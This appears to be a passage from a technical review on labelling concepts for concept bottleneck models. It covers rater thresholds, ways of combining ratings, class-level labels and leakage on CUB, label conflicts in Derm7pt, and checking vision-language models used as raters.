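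They explain this with a threshold model. A person compares the item with their idea of the category and says yes if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Adding a "maybe" option replaces one threshold with two, and both vary from one occasion to the next, just as the single threshold did. For example, someone unsure whether chess is a sport will also be unsure whether it is *definitely* a sport.

The option did help with general knowledge in their first experiment, raising consistency from 82% to 90%. People who said they were unsure of a fact said so again about 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for category membership. "Can't see" answers may behave more like the factual ones, since a microphone either hides the mouth or doesn't. That would be another reason to keep "can't see" separate from "borderline" on the form. A "borderline" answer still shows that a rater had doubts, but a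 single one is weak grounds for discarding an image.

A better way to set the band is to use the fitted curves or the answers of many raters, though this can remove a large share of the images. Suppose the researcher drops every image for which either of the realistic raters in the first table has a 10% to 90% probability of saying "present". That removes everything from a bend of 3 to a bend of 8, which is half of an evenly spread sample. In Hampton's 1998 analysis, 324 of 482 items had a share of "yes" answers between 5% and 95%, so dropping everything in that range would have removed two thirds of the items. Those lists covered the whole range from clear members to clear non-members, and a set of ordinary photographs might lose a smaller share.

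For an intervention that switches a concept on or off, leaving out borderline cases is usually the safest of the three remedies, provided that the researcher intervenes only on clear cases and reports how many images this excludes. If the people making corrections will have to handle every image, a graded label is worth the extra work.

### Photographs don't come in steps

The category-membership experiments used words, so they don't show how wide the borderline region is for a visual property. Measuring it on photographs is harder than the rendered-bird example suggests, because few properties vary alone. Birds with strongly curved bills often have long ones too. If a researcher sorts photographs by curvature, the raters may be responding to length instead, and the fitted threshold will still look plausible.

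One check is to fit the curve with both bend and length as inputs. If length affects the answers among bills with the same bend, the threshold for "curved" depends on length, as the threshold for "cup" depended on the handle. The check needs photographs of short curved bills and long straight ones, which may be rare.

An image generator can supply the missing combinations, but it may also change other features. If most curved bills in its training data belong to curlews, it could lengthen the bill and turn the plumage brown as it adds the bend. The researcher can measure length and colour at each step, and can add a control series in which only the length changes. If raters start saying "curved" partway along the control series, they aren't judging bend alone. Repeating the bend series on several kinds of bird would show whether a threshold measured on a curlew also holds for a parrot.

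Bend can at least be measured as an angle, but there is no agreed unit for how pointy a nose is or how rustic a scene looks. Researchers could ask people to rate the strength of the property, as McCloskey and Glucksberg did with typicality. Hampton found that the typicality at which half the people accepted an item differed between categories and tended to be higher for lists with more members. He attributes this mainly to how people use a rating scale, because they rated each category's items together and probably spread their ratings to suit the list. Similarly, the same nose could get a 4 among pointy noses and a 7 among round ones.

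Strength ratings can also reflect a different property from yes/no answers. Among items rated between 5 and 6 for typicality as fish, the share of people who counted them as fish ranged from 20% to 90%. Fewer people counted whales and porpoises as fish than expected from their typicality ratings, perhaps because people gave more weight to looks when rating typicality.

The slider on an image generator has no natural unit either. Suppose the bend grows with the square of the slider setting, so that the first half of the slider produces only a quarter of the bend. A's threshold, a bend of 4, falls at 6.3 on the slider, and B's, a bend of 6, falls at 7.7. The gap between the thresholds shrinks from 2 to 1.4, and on pictures spaced evenly along the slider the raters agree 86% of the time instead of 80%. On both scales, A's threshold comes before B's and the raters disagree about the same pictures.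 A study should therefore publish the pictures at each rater's threshold as well as the numbers, so that readers can see where "curved" begins.

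## Combining ratings into labels for images or for classes

If one rater starts calling beaks curved at a bend of 4 and another starts at 6, they will disagree about some photographs. Training a concept bottleneck model requires a single value, and how the researcher combines the ratings affects what the label means.

### From several answers to one value

If three out of five raters say that a beak is curved, a majority vote labels it 1. This is reasonable if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong about the photograph and the raters make mistakes independently. But the beak then has the same label as one that all five raters called curved.

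The share of raters who said yes, here 0.6, preserves how the five raters split. Using it as a label assumes that the five are a fair sample of the people whose use of the word matters. It also makes corrections harder, because in a model trained on shares, a score of 1 means that everyone would call the beak curved, but a person correcting the score for one photograph knows only what they would call it themselves.

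Both methods count every rater equally. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a model that gives more weight to accurate raters and estimates their accuracy without knowing any of the right answers:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer for each image.
2. Compare each rater's answers with the provisional ones, to estimate how often that rater recognises the concept when it is present and when it is absent.
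3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each image shows the concept.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

Suppose rater A turns out to be right 95% of the time, and B and C 60% of the time. A says "present", and B and C say "absent". If half of all images show the concept, then

P(present) = (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.89

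The majority vote would have been "absent". For a concept present in only 4.5% of images, the same three answers give a probability of 0.28, because the model's estimate also depends on prevalence.

The model assumes that every image has one right answer, that raters err independently, and that each rater is equally accurate on all images that show the concept, and likewise on all that don't. The last assumption fails for borderline beaks, because everyone is less accurate on them. If raters mean different things by a word, the first assumption fails too. For example, suppose a seventh rater, who looks at the toe, is added for the six shoes that three raters judged by the toe and three by the heel. The provisional answers now follow the toe rule. The heel raters match them on only two of the six shoes, which is worse than guessing, so the model treats a heel rater's "open" as evidence that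 the shoe is *not* open. The three heel raters then appear to be bad raters. Researchers should therefore check for different meanings before they weight raters by accuracy.

Medical datasets often use adjudication, in which experts settle disagreements. For the knee X-rays in the study by Koh and colleagues, two radiologists graded the arthritis in each image. If they disagreed about whether the grade was above or below a standard threshold, or about how the knee had changed since an earlier visit, a third radiologist graded the image too. If the third grade matched neither of the others, all three met to agree on a grade. For other disagreements, the more senior radiologist's grade stood. Only one reader rated most of the concepts, including bone spurs, so those ratings did not need combining.

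| Method | Label when 3 of 5 raters say "present" | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | Each rater is usually right about this image |
| Share of raters | 0.6 | The raters represent the people who will use the concept |
| Dawid and Skene's model | Depends on which three | Each image has one right answer, and raters err independently |
| Adjudication | Whatever the experts settle on | Discussion or seniority leads to a better answer |
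| Class-level label | Depends on the other images in the class | Every member of the class shows the property |

### One label for every bird of a species

CUB has only one worker's answers for each photograph, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote across all the photographs of a species, about 59 on average. They wanted to remove inconsistencies, such as one worker calling a belly "red" and another calling it "rufous". If most workers would choose "red" for a species and the other answers are mistakes, a vote over 59 photographs will remove nearly all of the mistakes.

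Majority voting works less well when workers split their answers between near-synonyms. Suppose workers mark the belly as "red" in 45% of a species' photographs, "rufous" in another 40%, and some other colour in the rest. Neither colour has a majority, so the species gets neither label, even though workers chose a reddish colour for 85% of the photographs. Merging the two colours before the vote would avoid this.

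The ten-species minimum, which cut the list from 312 attributes to 112, leaves more examples for learning each concept. But it also removes any mark unique to one species, which may be what a birdwatcher would look for.

Koh and colleagues acknowledged that birds of one species don't always look alike, because parts can be hidden and appearance can differ by sex and age. Suppose a species has 60 photographs, of which 33 show males with a black cap and 27 show females without one. A majority vote gives all 60 the label "black cap". Now suppose another species has 60 photographs, all of birds that look like these females. With labels for individual photographs, a model would learn that a bird without a cap has a 31% chance of belonging to the first species (27 out of 87), but with class-level labels it would learn that the chance is zero. If the model trained on class-level labels predicts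 a black cap for a female and a person corrects that mistake, the model rules out the right species.

### Where species labels and photographs disagree

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues compared each photograph's original labels with the labels of its species and found that about 82% matched. When they kept only the answers that workers had marked as definite, about 55% of the total, the match rate rose only to 84%, so most of the disagreement doesn't come from workers who were unsure.

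In 64–65% of the conflicts, the worker saw the property but the class-level label marks it as absent, the reverse of the black-cap example. This happens when only a minority of a species' photographs show the property. If 45% of the photographs had shown males, the vote would have marked the black cap as absent for every photograph, including those of males.

The 82% also overstates how well the two sets of labels agree, because most attributes are absent from most birds. If 20% of the class-level labels were "present", then given the direction of the conflicts, agreement on positives would be only about 60%.

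In an appendix, Saralajew and colleagues nevertheless call the two sets of labels "substantially consistent", because models trained on either set match the other on 78–84% of labels. One of these results suggests that the vote within species may be unnecessary. Two standard models trained on the labels for individual photographs matched those labels about 80% of the time, but matched the class-level labels, which they weren't trained on, 84% of the time. This is probably because a network trained on thousands of noisy answers learns the typical answer for birds that look a certain way. The effect is like a vote among similar photographs, but birds of the same species can still have different labels.

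### High concept accuracy from recognising the species

A model that reproduced every worker's answer exactly would have a concept accuracy of 82% against the class-level labels. Koh and colleagues' models reached about 97%. Some of the 18% disagreement comes from workers' mistakes, so a careful observer could probably do somewhat better than 82%. But to get close to 100%, a model has to predict properties that the photograph doesn't show.

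Class-level labels work like a lookup table with one row of 112 answers per species. A model that identifies every species correctly could output the matching row each time and get perfect concept accuracy without using any information from the beak or wings. Misidentifying a species lowers concept accuracy only slightly, because similar species share most of their answers. If a model identified 80% of birds correctly and the wrong rows still had 90% of the right answers, its concept accuracy would be 98%.

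To estimate how well the concepts predict a bird's species, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers only on the workers' labels for each photograph. The best one identified 37.5% of birds correctly. Random guessing among the 200 species would give 0.5%, and standard concept models exceed 70%.

Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as a rough reference point, not an upper limit. The labels contain errors, and a model that sees the photograph can use shades of colour that a yes/no answer leaves out. The figure reflects workers' errors, hidden parts, variation within species and missing concepts, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It doesn't show that 112 attributes are too few in principle, because after the vote every species has a different row.

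### How the class gets into a concept score

Leakage is information about the class that reaches a prediction through a concept score without being part of the concept. Suppose curlews and ibises both have the label "curved beak", but a model usually scores curlews at 0.93 and ibises at 0.97. The label can't distinguish the two birds, but the score can. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this kind of leakage, called task leakage, as

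I(score; class) > I(label; class)

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A score can also contain more information than its label does about a different concept, such as when the score for "curved" reveals the length of the beak. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) developed a separate measure for each kind of leakage.

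Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between the curlew and the ibis. With class-level labels, however, a row of 112 zeros and ones can still identify the species, so rounding isn't enough to prevent leakage, although researchers often treat it as a fix.

Saralajew and colleagues tested this by training simple linear classifiers to identify the species from a model's concept scores alone. They used a concept bottleneck model and a concept embedding model. The embedding model represents each concept by a score and a list of numbers, and predicts the species from the lists.

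| Model | Training labels | Model's own species accuracy | Accuracy from its scores | Accuracy from its rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | Image-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding | Image-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With class-level labels, rounding makes almost no difference. In another test, the researchers rounded the embedding model's scores and picked the species whose row differed from the rounded scores in the fewest places. This gave the right species 70.5% of the time, and the closest row differed in about four of 112 places on average.

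The embedding model also bypasses its scores. When trained on image-level labels, it was 15 percentage points more accurate than a linear classifier given its scores. The linear classifier closed this gap when it received the lists of numbers instead. A person who inspects only the scores therefore doesn't see everything the prediction depends on. The bottleneck model's gaps are smaller, and may arise partly because the model learned to predict the species during training, while the linear classifiers were added afterwards.

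### How much of the picture each score can use

The next experiment varied how much of the bird could influence a single concept score. In ResNet50, a standard network, a score can depend on most or all of a photograph. BagNets compute features from small square patches, so each score comes from one patch. The photographs were 224 by 224 pixels, and the labels were class-level.

| Area each score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
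|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Most of the species information disappears when the scores can't depend on the whole bird. Some of this loss is legitimate, because a 9-by-9-pixel patch is too small to show the shape of a wing. ResNet50 and the BagNets also differ in other ways, so Saralajew and colleagues don't attribute the whole drop to patch size.

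They note that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the workers' labels support. The match is loose, because the same network reached only 25% when trained on image-level labels, but 43% and 25% are both much closer to 37.5% than to 72%.

The team examined three other features of the models:

- Training the 33-pixel network to predict the species along with the concepts raised the species accuracy from 43% to 55%, but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The network changed its concept scores to make them more useful for identifying birds.
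- Standard models compute all concepts from one shared set of features. Giving each concept its own features raised both accuracies, so in this design sharing wasn't the source of the extra species information.
- In a standard bottleneck model, larger activations push up many concept scores at once. Differences in size explained 99.7% of the variation in the scores. When the researchers fixed the sizes, species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy changed by only about one percentage point.

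### The head stands in for the wing

Small patches also show where the evidence for each concept comes from. CUB records the position of each body part, so Saralajew and colleagues could check whether the patch with the highest score was within about 34 pixels of the right part. They ran this check on the 33-pixel network, using only cases in which it had correctly predicted a visible property.

| Body part the concept describes | Near the right part, class-level training | Near the right part, image-level training |
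|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the network mostly used the head to predict properties of the body, wings and tail. Heads are good for telling species apart, and all birds of a species share the same class-level labels, so identifying the species is enough to predict the rest. Two birds of the same species can have different image-level wing labels, so using image-level labels weakened this shortcut but didn't remove it. Results for legs and tails were poor with both kinds of labels, possibly because these parts are small.

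In a stricter test, the researchers took pairs of concepts with the same description but different body parts, such as a white belly and a white throat, and checked whether the patch was closer to the correct part than to the other. The network succeeded 51.9% of the time with class-level labels and 56.9% with image-level labels, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also blurred the part that a concept describes and measured how far the concept's score fell. If the score for "striped wing" depends on the wing, blurring the wing should lower it more than blurring a random area. In the 33-pixel network, scores fell by 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.36 more than for a random area. Most of this drop came from head concepts. Blurring the head lowered their scores by 0.76, but blurring another part lowered the scores of the concepts describing it by only 0.14.

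Blurring the part lowered the concept embedding model's scores by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 0.02 more than blurring a random area did. But it changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so the model had lost evidence that mattered to its prediction even though its concept scores barely changed. The two models use different scales, networks and crops, so their drops aren't directly comparable, but the embedding model's result doesn't depend on that comparison.

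In a model like this, a person who looks at a wing and corrects "striped wing" changes a score that may depend on the bird's head. Saralajew and colleagues show that the conditions for a meaningful intervention are missing, but they didn't test any corrections, so they didn't measure how often interventions go wrong. They also used only one dataset, and another may not have a part that identifies the class as well as a bird's head does.

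### When leakage helps

Removing all leakage can leave a model that is too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most real concept sets are incomplete, meaning that they miss some of the information an image contains about its class. A model that can use only its concepts will do badly at identifying reptiles if it has no concept for scales.

He tested this on a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. A model restricted to the concepts identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while a model that also had 500 unconstrained values identified 73.3%. Both predicted the concepts about equally well. A photograph with a concept scored higher than one without it 93.9% of the time for the restricted model and 93.7% for the other.

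Extra values can make corrections useless, because the model may learn to make predictions without using the concepts. Koh and colleagues had already warned that such a side channel may also carry information about the concept a person is trying to change. For example, if the extra values also encode the curve of a beak and a person changes "curved beak" from 0 to 1, the concept score now indicates a curved beak while the extra values still indicate a straight one.

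Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for the missing concepts and the information about each named concept stays in the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage both, he adds a training penalty for wrong class predictions made after every concept has been set to its labelled value. With this penalty, the model with 500 extra values responded well to corrections, and its species predictions relied on nearly the same concepts as the restricted model's. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, compared with 2.0 without the penalty. Two restricted models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5.

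These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections. They don't show that the concept scores in his model depend on the right part of the bird, because both the concept accuracy and the corrected values came from the dataset's labels. A score for "striped wing" that depended on the head could pass these tests. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, and ask researchers to find out where a model's extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. The two papers are compatible because extra information about the species is acceptable in separate values, but makes a concept score misleading if it replaces the evidence a person would look at.

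### Identical concepts, different diagnoses

Incomplete concepts and wrong labels can both limit accuracy, and the limit alone doesn't show which is responsible. *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro, 2026) calculates such a limit for Derm7pt, a dataset of 1,011 magnified photographs of skin lesions. Each photograph has a diagnosis and labels for seven features that doctors use to detect melanoma, such as irregular streaks or a blue-whitish veil.

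They grouped the photographs by their combination of labels, or profile. Of the 305 profiles, 50 included both melanomas and other lesions. One of these covers four photographs that all show irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, and a blue-whitish veil. Two show melanomas and two show other lesions. A model that receives only the seven labels has to give all four the same diagnosis, so it gets at most two right.

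The same reasoning gives the limit for the whole dataset. The 255 profiles without conflicts cover 705 photographs, and a model could get all of them right. The other 50 profiles cover 306 photographs. If the model always chooses the more common diagnosis in each profile, it gets 226 of these right:

(705 + 226) / 1,011 = 92.1%

No training method can exceed 92.1% on the full dataset if the model uses only yes/no or categorical labels. The limit is probably lower for new patients, because a profile with only one photograph can't contain a conflict, but the next lesion with that profile might have a different diagnosis. The limit for a particular test set can be higher or lower, depending on how many of the conflicting photographs it contains.

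Conflicts affect 54% of the melanomas and 22% of the other lesions, so the seven features are least informative about melanoma, the disease they are meant to detect.

One pair of photographs suggests that wrong labels are part of the problem. Both lesions have the same profile, with hairpin-shaped blood vessels as the only feature marked present, but one is a melanoma and the other is a harmless growth called a seborrheic keratosis. Nápoles and colleagues thought the photographs showed irregular pigmentation and vessels of a different shape in the melanoma, and regular pigmentation in the harmless growth. Those labels would remove the conflict. But they already knew the diagnoses, which may have influenced what they saw, and they say that dermatologists would need to confirm their reading.

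Across the dataset, they measure how evenly the diagnoses are split within each conflicting profile. They attribute a split to labelling noise if the rarer diagnosis accounts for less than 20% of the photographs, and take the average share of 31% as a sign of real ambiguity. The average is weak evidence of ambiguity because many profiles are tiny. In a profile with only two photographs, a single labelling mistake can produce a 50% split. Four of the five most evenly split profiles they list have two photographs.

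Missing concepts are a more convincing explanation in *DermKG* (2026), which links 48 skin concepts to specific diseases. Even with labels from dermatologists, the best possible accuracy was 38.9%, because many diseases share short descriptions such as "erythematous plaque" (a raised red patch). Labelling the patch more carefully wouldn't tell those diseases apart. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) also uses 48 concepts, but for broader diagnoses. To estimate the limit, the researchers tested a model on the same cases they had fitted it to. Its average precision was still only 0.56, where 1 means that every true case ranks above every other case.

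To find out which explanation applies to Derm7pt, several dermatologists could relabel the 306 conflicting photographs and, for comparison, a random sample of the others, without knowing the diagnoses. If they agree and their labels separate the melanomas from the other lesions, the old labels were wrong. If they agree and the conflicts remain, the seven features are not enough, or some of the diagnoses are wrong. If they disagree, the definitions need work before anyone can tell which explanation is right.

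Nápoles and colleagues removed the conflicting photographs instead, because relabelling is expensive. This makes 100% accuracy possible in principle on the remaining 705, and the best of 19 networks reached 90% on the test photographs among them. But it discards 136 of the 252 melanomas, and doctors will continue to see lesions like them. It also doesn't show whether the conflicts came from wrong labels or a missing concept, which need different repairs. Wrong labels need correcting, because the model has learned to associate them with the wrong diagnosis. A missing concept needs to be added, because without it a dermatologist could correct all seven existing scores and still not get the right diagnosis from the model.

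## Using vision-language models as raters

Relabelling a dataset by hand takes a lot of work. Five answers for each of CUB's 312 attributes on all 11,788 photographs would come to 18.4 million answers. Many researchers therefore use vision-language models to label the images, often with concept names that a language model has proposed.

### How models produce the labels

The researcher gives a language model the name of a class, such as a bird species, and asks for visual features that identify it. These lists need checking, because unsuitable features can remain even after filtering. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) shows that published lists for CUB include "loud, rasping voice", which no photograph can show, and "a Mohs hardness of 10", which describes minerals. The original researchers had filtered the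 lists, but both entries remained.

A vision-language model then rates every image for every name, and its output can take three forms. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, gives a similarity score. It turns the image and the concept's name into two lists of numbers, u and v, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score has no natural cut-off. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which CLIP's highest scores for a yellow bird include 0.31 for "yellow throat" and 0.27 for "yellow bill". Neither score shows whether the concept is present. Researchers need some labelled images to choose a cut-off, which may differ between concepts.

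Chat models such as LLaVA can answer a yes/no question about an image. Debole and colleagues allowed only "yes" or "no" and recorded "absent" whenever the model failed twice to give a usable answer, so some of their "absent" labels mean only that the model gave no usable answer.

Detectors such as Grounding DINO draw a box around each match to a text prompt and give it a confidence score. A researcher can then check whether the box for "hooked beak" is on the beak, though a well-placed box doesn't prove that the beak is hooked.

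### Good class predictions from poor concept labels

Debole and colleagues compared labels from all three kinds of rater with the existing labels on CelebA, CUB and Shapes3d, a set of computer-rendered scenes with 42 concepts for colour, size and shape. They used the datasets' own concept names, so invented names couldn't affect the results. In the table, precision is the share of a model's labels that match the existing ones, and recall is the share of existing labels that the model reproduces. Both are averages over the concepts.

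| Rater | Shapes3d: precision, recall | CelebA: precision, recall | CUB: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 |

The poor results on Shapes3d may be partly due to the names it uses. Its eight sizes include "slightly big", "big" and "very big", and its labels come from the rendering software. People might not reproduce these labels either, but the study didn't test this.

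The good results on CUB have a different problem, because the models were given information about the image's class. The prompt for LLaVA-Phi3 names the class before asking about the concept, so the model could answer using facts about the species learned in training. *VLG-CBM* (2024), which introduced the Grounding DINO method, prompts the detector only with concepts listed for the image's own class. If that list matches the species' labels, precision will be high wherever the detector draws its boxes. The class is much more informative about the concepts on CUB, which has 200 species, than on CelebA, where the class is the person's gender. This could explain much of the difference in results between the two datasets.

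The researchers then trained concept bottleneck models on these labels. Their 2025 paper reports many concept scores below 0.5, which would be worse than guessing on the usual scale. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) shares some authors with that paper and tests the same designs. It reports a standard measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows AUC for the concepts and F1, which combines precision and recall, for the class predictions.

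| Source of concept labels | Shapes3d: class F1, concept AUC | CelebA: class F1, concept AUC | CUB: class F1, concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's own labels | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96, 0.93 | 0.69, 0.97 |
| CLIP, scores used directly (LaBo) | 0.76, 0.72 | 0.98, 0.66 | 0.27, 0.66 |
| CLIP, scores used to train a new network (LF-CBM) | 0.96, 0.72 | 0.99, 0.68 | 0.67, 0.45 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.49, 0.68 | 0.98, 0.62 | 0.60, 0.91 |

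On CelebA, all three models trained without human concept labels predict gender better than the model trained with them, although the three models' concept scores are much worse. On CUB, LF-CBM identifies species nearly as well as the model trained with human labels, but its concept scores are slightly worse than guessing. Raising its "striped wing" score for a bird would make that bird's scores more like those of other high-scoring birds, which may not have striped wings.

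CelebA's labels are a weak standard for concepts such as "pointy nose", so some of the mismatch there may come from the labels. But label quality doesn't explain the results on Shapes3d, where the images are generated by software and the true colour of every wall is known.

The 2025 study also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each concept score carries information about only one concept. On CelebA, the human-labelled model got 0.74 and the three others got between 0.21 and 0.29. Leakage was less consistent. On CelebA it was 0.41 with human labels and 0.92 with Grounding DINO's, but on CUB the human-labelled model leaked more than any other model in the table. Leakage also tends to be low for models that predict the class badly, so a low value doesn't show that the concepts are sound.

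Selvaraj and colleagues found a similar gap with CLIP, which reached 75.8% class accuracy on CUB but only 24.4% concept accuracy. The concept accuracy is hard to interpret because most of the 312 attributes are absent from any one bird, so answering "absent" every time would match about 90% of the labels. Either the measure is stricter than a simple match rate, or CLIP marked far too many concepts as present. CLIP also tended to assign a bird's main colour to its other parts, which is more informative than the accuracy figure.

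### Newer models

CLIP dates from 2021 and LLaVA-Phi3 is small, so these results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. Debole and colleagues left out larger models because of how much computing they require. *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* reports that large models predict concepts accurately after being trained for the task.

*DifFRACT* (2026), a study of how image generators work internally, used the open model Qwen3.6 as an extra rater. In four of the five experiments with three human annotators, the model agreed with each person about as often as two people agreed with each other. In the experiments with one annotator, its agreement with the annotator was at least 81% for three tasks, including negation and colour leakage, but only 72% for counting objects and 63% for reflections.

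The reflections matter most here because the raters had to judge whether a reflection was gone. In one group of 85 pictures, the annotator judged it removed in 44 (52%) and the model in 16 (19%). The same intervention therefore appears almost three times as successful when the annotator rates it. With only one annotator, we can't tell whether a second person would have agreed with the model.

*Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) examined attributes on which several vision-language models strongly agree, such as hair colour and age group. When the models disagreed with the human labels, the cause was often human error, but it was also often a related attribute in the image. A researcher has to look at the images to tell which cause applies.

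### Checking a model against several people

A validation study should test each concept separately, on the images that the model will label:

1. Fix the definition, the prompt and the model version, then let the model rate every image.
2. For each concept, divide the images by the model's score into clearly present, near the cut-off and clearly absent. Draw a random sample from each group. If the model gives only yes/no answers, use those as the groups.
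3. Have several people rate the sampled images independently, with the same definition and crop, without showing them the model's answers.
4. Calculate the agreement between the model and each person, and between each pair of people. Weight each group by its size in the full dataset.
5. Repeat the model's ratings with reworded prompts.

Hiding the model's answers from reviewers is important. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), reviewers saw each proposed answer and marked it correct or incorrect, and they agreed with each other 98.3% of the time. This method works for catching obvious mistakes, but when a beak is a borderline case, seeing the proposed answer could sway all the reviewers the same way.

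The researcher should compare the model with individual people rather than with their majority vote, because a model that is only as accurate as one person can match the majority more often than two people match each other. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, any two of them agree on 68% of images. A model that is also right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, would match their majority vote on about 77%.

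*Believing without Seeing* (2025) compared automated scores for two qualities of model explanations with the judgments of two individual experts on 100 examples. For "visual fidelity", the kappa between the experts was 0.68, and the automated score's kappa with each expert was 0.51 and 0.49. This suggests that the experts share a standard that the score only partly captures. For "contrastiveness", the kappa between the experts was only 0.46, and the score's kappa with each was 0.44 and 0.39. Here the score agrees with each expert nearly as well as they agree with each other, but the experts agree too little for a better model to fix the label. Both interpretations are tentative with only 100 examples.

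### A rare concept behind a good average

Suppose a model labels four concepts in 10,000 bird photographs. It marks "hooked beak" as present in 300 photographs, scores 700 just below the cut-off and gives the other 9,000 low scores. Five people rate a sample from each group.

| Group | Photographs | Sampled | "Present" answers from an average rater | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
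| Marked present | 300 | 100 | 40 | 120 |
| Just below the cut-off | 700 | 100 | 10 | 70 |
| Low score | 9,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

An average rater would therefore see a hooked beak in about 190 photographs. The model and the rater both mark 120 photographs, the model alone marks 180, and the rater alone marks 70, so they disagree on 2.5% of the total. Their agreement on positives is 2 × 120 / (300 + 190), or 0.49.

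| Concept | Model and person: all answers | Two people: all answers | Model and person: positives | Two people: positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White belly | 93% | 94% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Striped wing | 90% | 90% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Yellow breast | 94% | 95% | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Hooked beak | 97.5% | 99.4% | 0.49 | 0.84 |

The model's average agreement with people is 93.6%, and its agreement is highest for "hooked beak" of the four concepts. But an average rater would reject 60% of the model's "hooked beak" labels. People agree well with each other on this concept, so its definition is usable and the model is applying it poorly.

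Most of the rejected photographs might turn out to show hawks facing away from the camera. The model would then be labelling birds that usually have hooked beaks, much as class-level labels do.

The low-score group needs a large sample. Even if a sample of 300 photographs contains no hooked beaks, the true rate in the group could be as high as 1%, which would mean 90 missed birds. The model would then have found 43% of the hooked beaks instead of 63%.

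### Rewording the question

Human raters can ask what a word means, but a vision-language model has only the prompt, so the prompt's wording is part of the measurement. For "hooked beak", the researcher could also ask "Does the tip of the upper bill bend down over the lower bill?" and "Is the end of this bird's beak hooked?"

If the model marks the concept as present in 300, 140 and 520 photographs under the three prompts, the label depends heavily on the researcher's choice of words. Agreement on positives between the second and third prompts can't exceed 2 × 140 / (140 + 520), or 0.42, even if the third prompt's positives include all of the second's. The researcher can choose the prompt whose labels best match people's on half of the rated sample, then report its agreement with people on the other half. Using the same images to choose the prompt and report its agreement would overstate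 that agreement.

The model can correctly give different answers to the two wordings, because the second is narrower and may exclude a beak that curves along its whole length. If people who read the same wordings change their answers in the same way, the model is following the definition. The researcher should therefore give human raters the rewordings too, at least for the photographs on which the model's answers differ between prompts.

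If a prompt names the class, the researcher should also check whether the name affects the model's answer. The researcher can ask about the same photograph with the correct species name, with no name, and with the name of a species that lacks the concept. If the model's answer about a visible hooked beak changes from "yes" to "no" when the name changes, the label depends on the text. Labels for interventions should come from a prompt without the class name.

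### Consistency and agreement between models

Model raters are cheap enough to rate every image, they don't tire, and a researcher can publish the exact prompt. When a person repeats an answer, that is some evidence that they are applying a rule, but a model may repeat an answer only because of a setting. *DifFRACT* had its model choose the most likely next word every time, which should produce the same answer whenever the prompt and image are the same. A model can also be consistently wrong, for example by mistaking every hawk's back for a hooked beak.

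A second model also cannot replace a second person. If two models each mislabel 10% of the photographs independently, both are wrong on only 1%. If they learned the same association from similar training data, both might be wrong on 9%, and their labels would match on 98%. Dawid and Skene's method would treat their shared mistakes as independent confirmation and give both models more weight, so three such models could override the labels of two careful people.

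### Adding a few human labels

Selvaraj and colleagues used human labels to train an extra layer on top of CLIP. Concept accuracy rose from 24.4% to 63.5% on CUB, using 30% of the available labels, and from 49.0% to 81.1% on AwA2, a set of animal photographs. The training also pushes photographs of the same class towards the same concept scores. After training, the top concepts for a chimpanzee in one AwA2 example included "smelly" and "fast", which a still photograph can't show. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising the animal.

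The method in *Concepts Worth Having* needs fewer labels. People label 340 images, and the method estimates the concepts in a new image from the labelled images that CLIP represents similarly. On CelebA, its concept AUC was 0.82, compared with at most 0.68 for the three designs without human labels. On a set of skin lesion photographs, it was 0.88, compared with at most 0.57.

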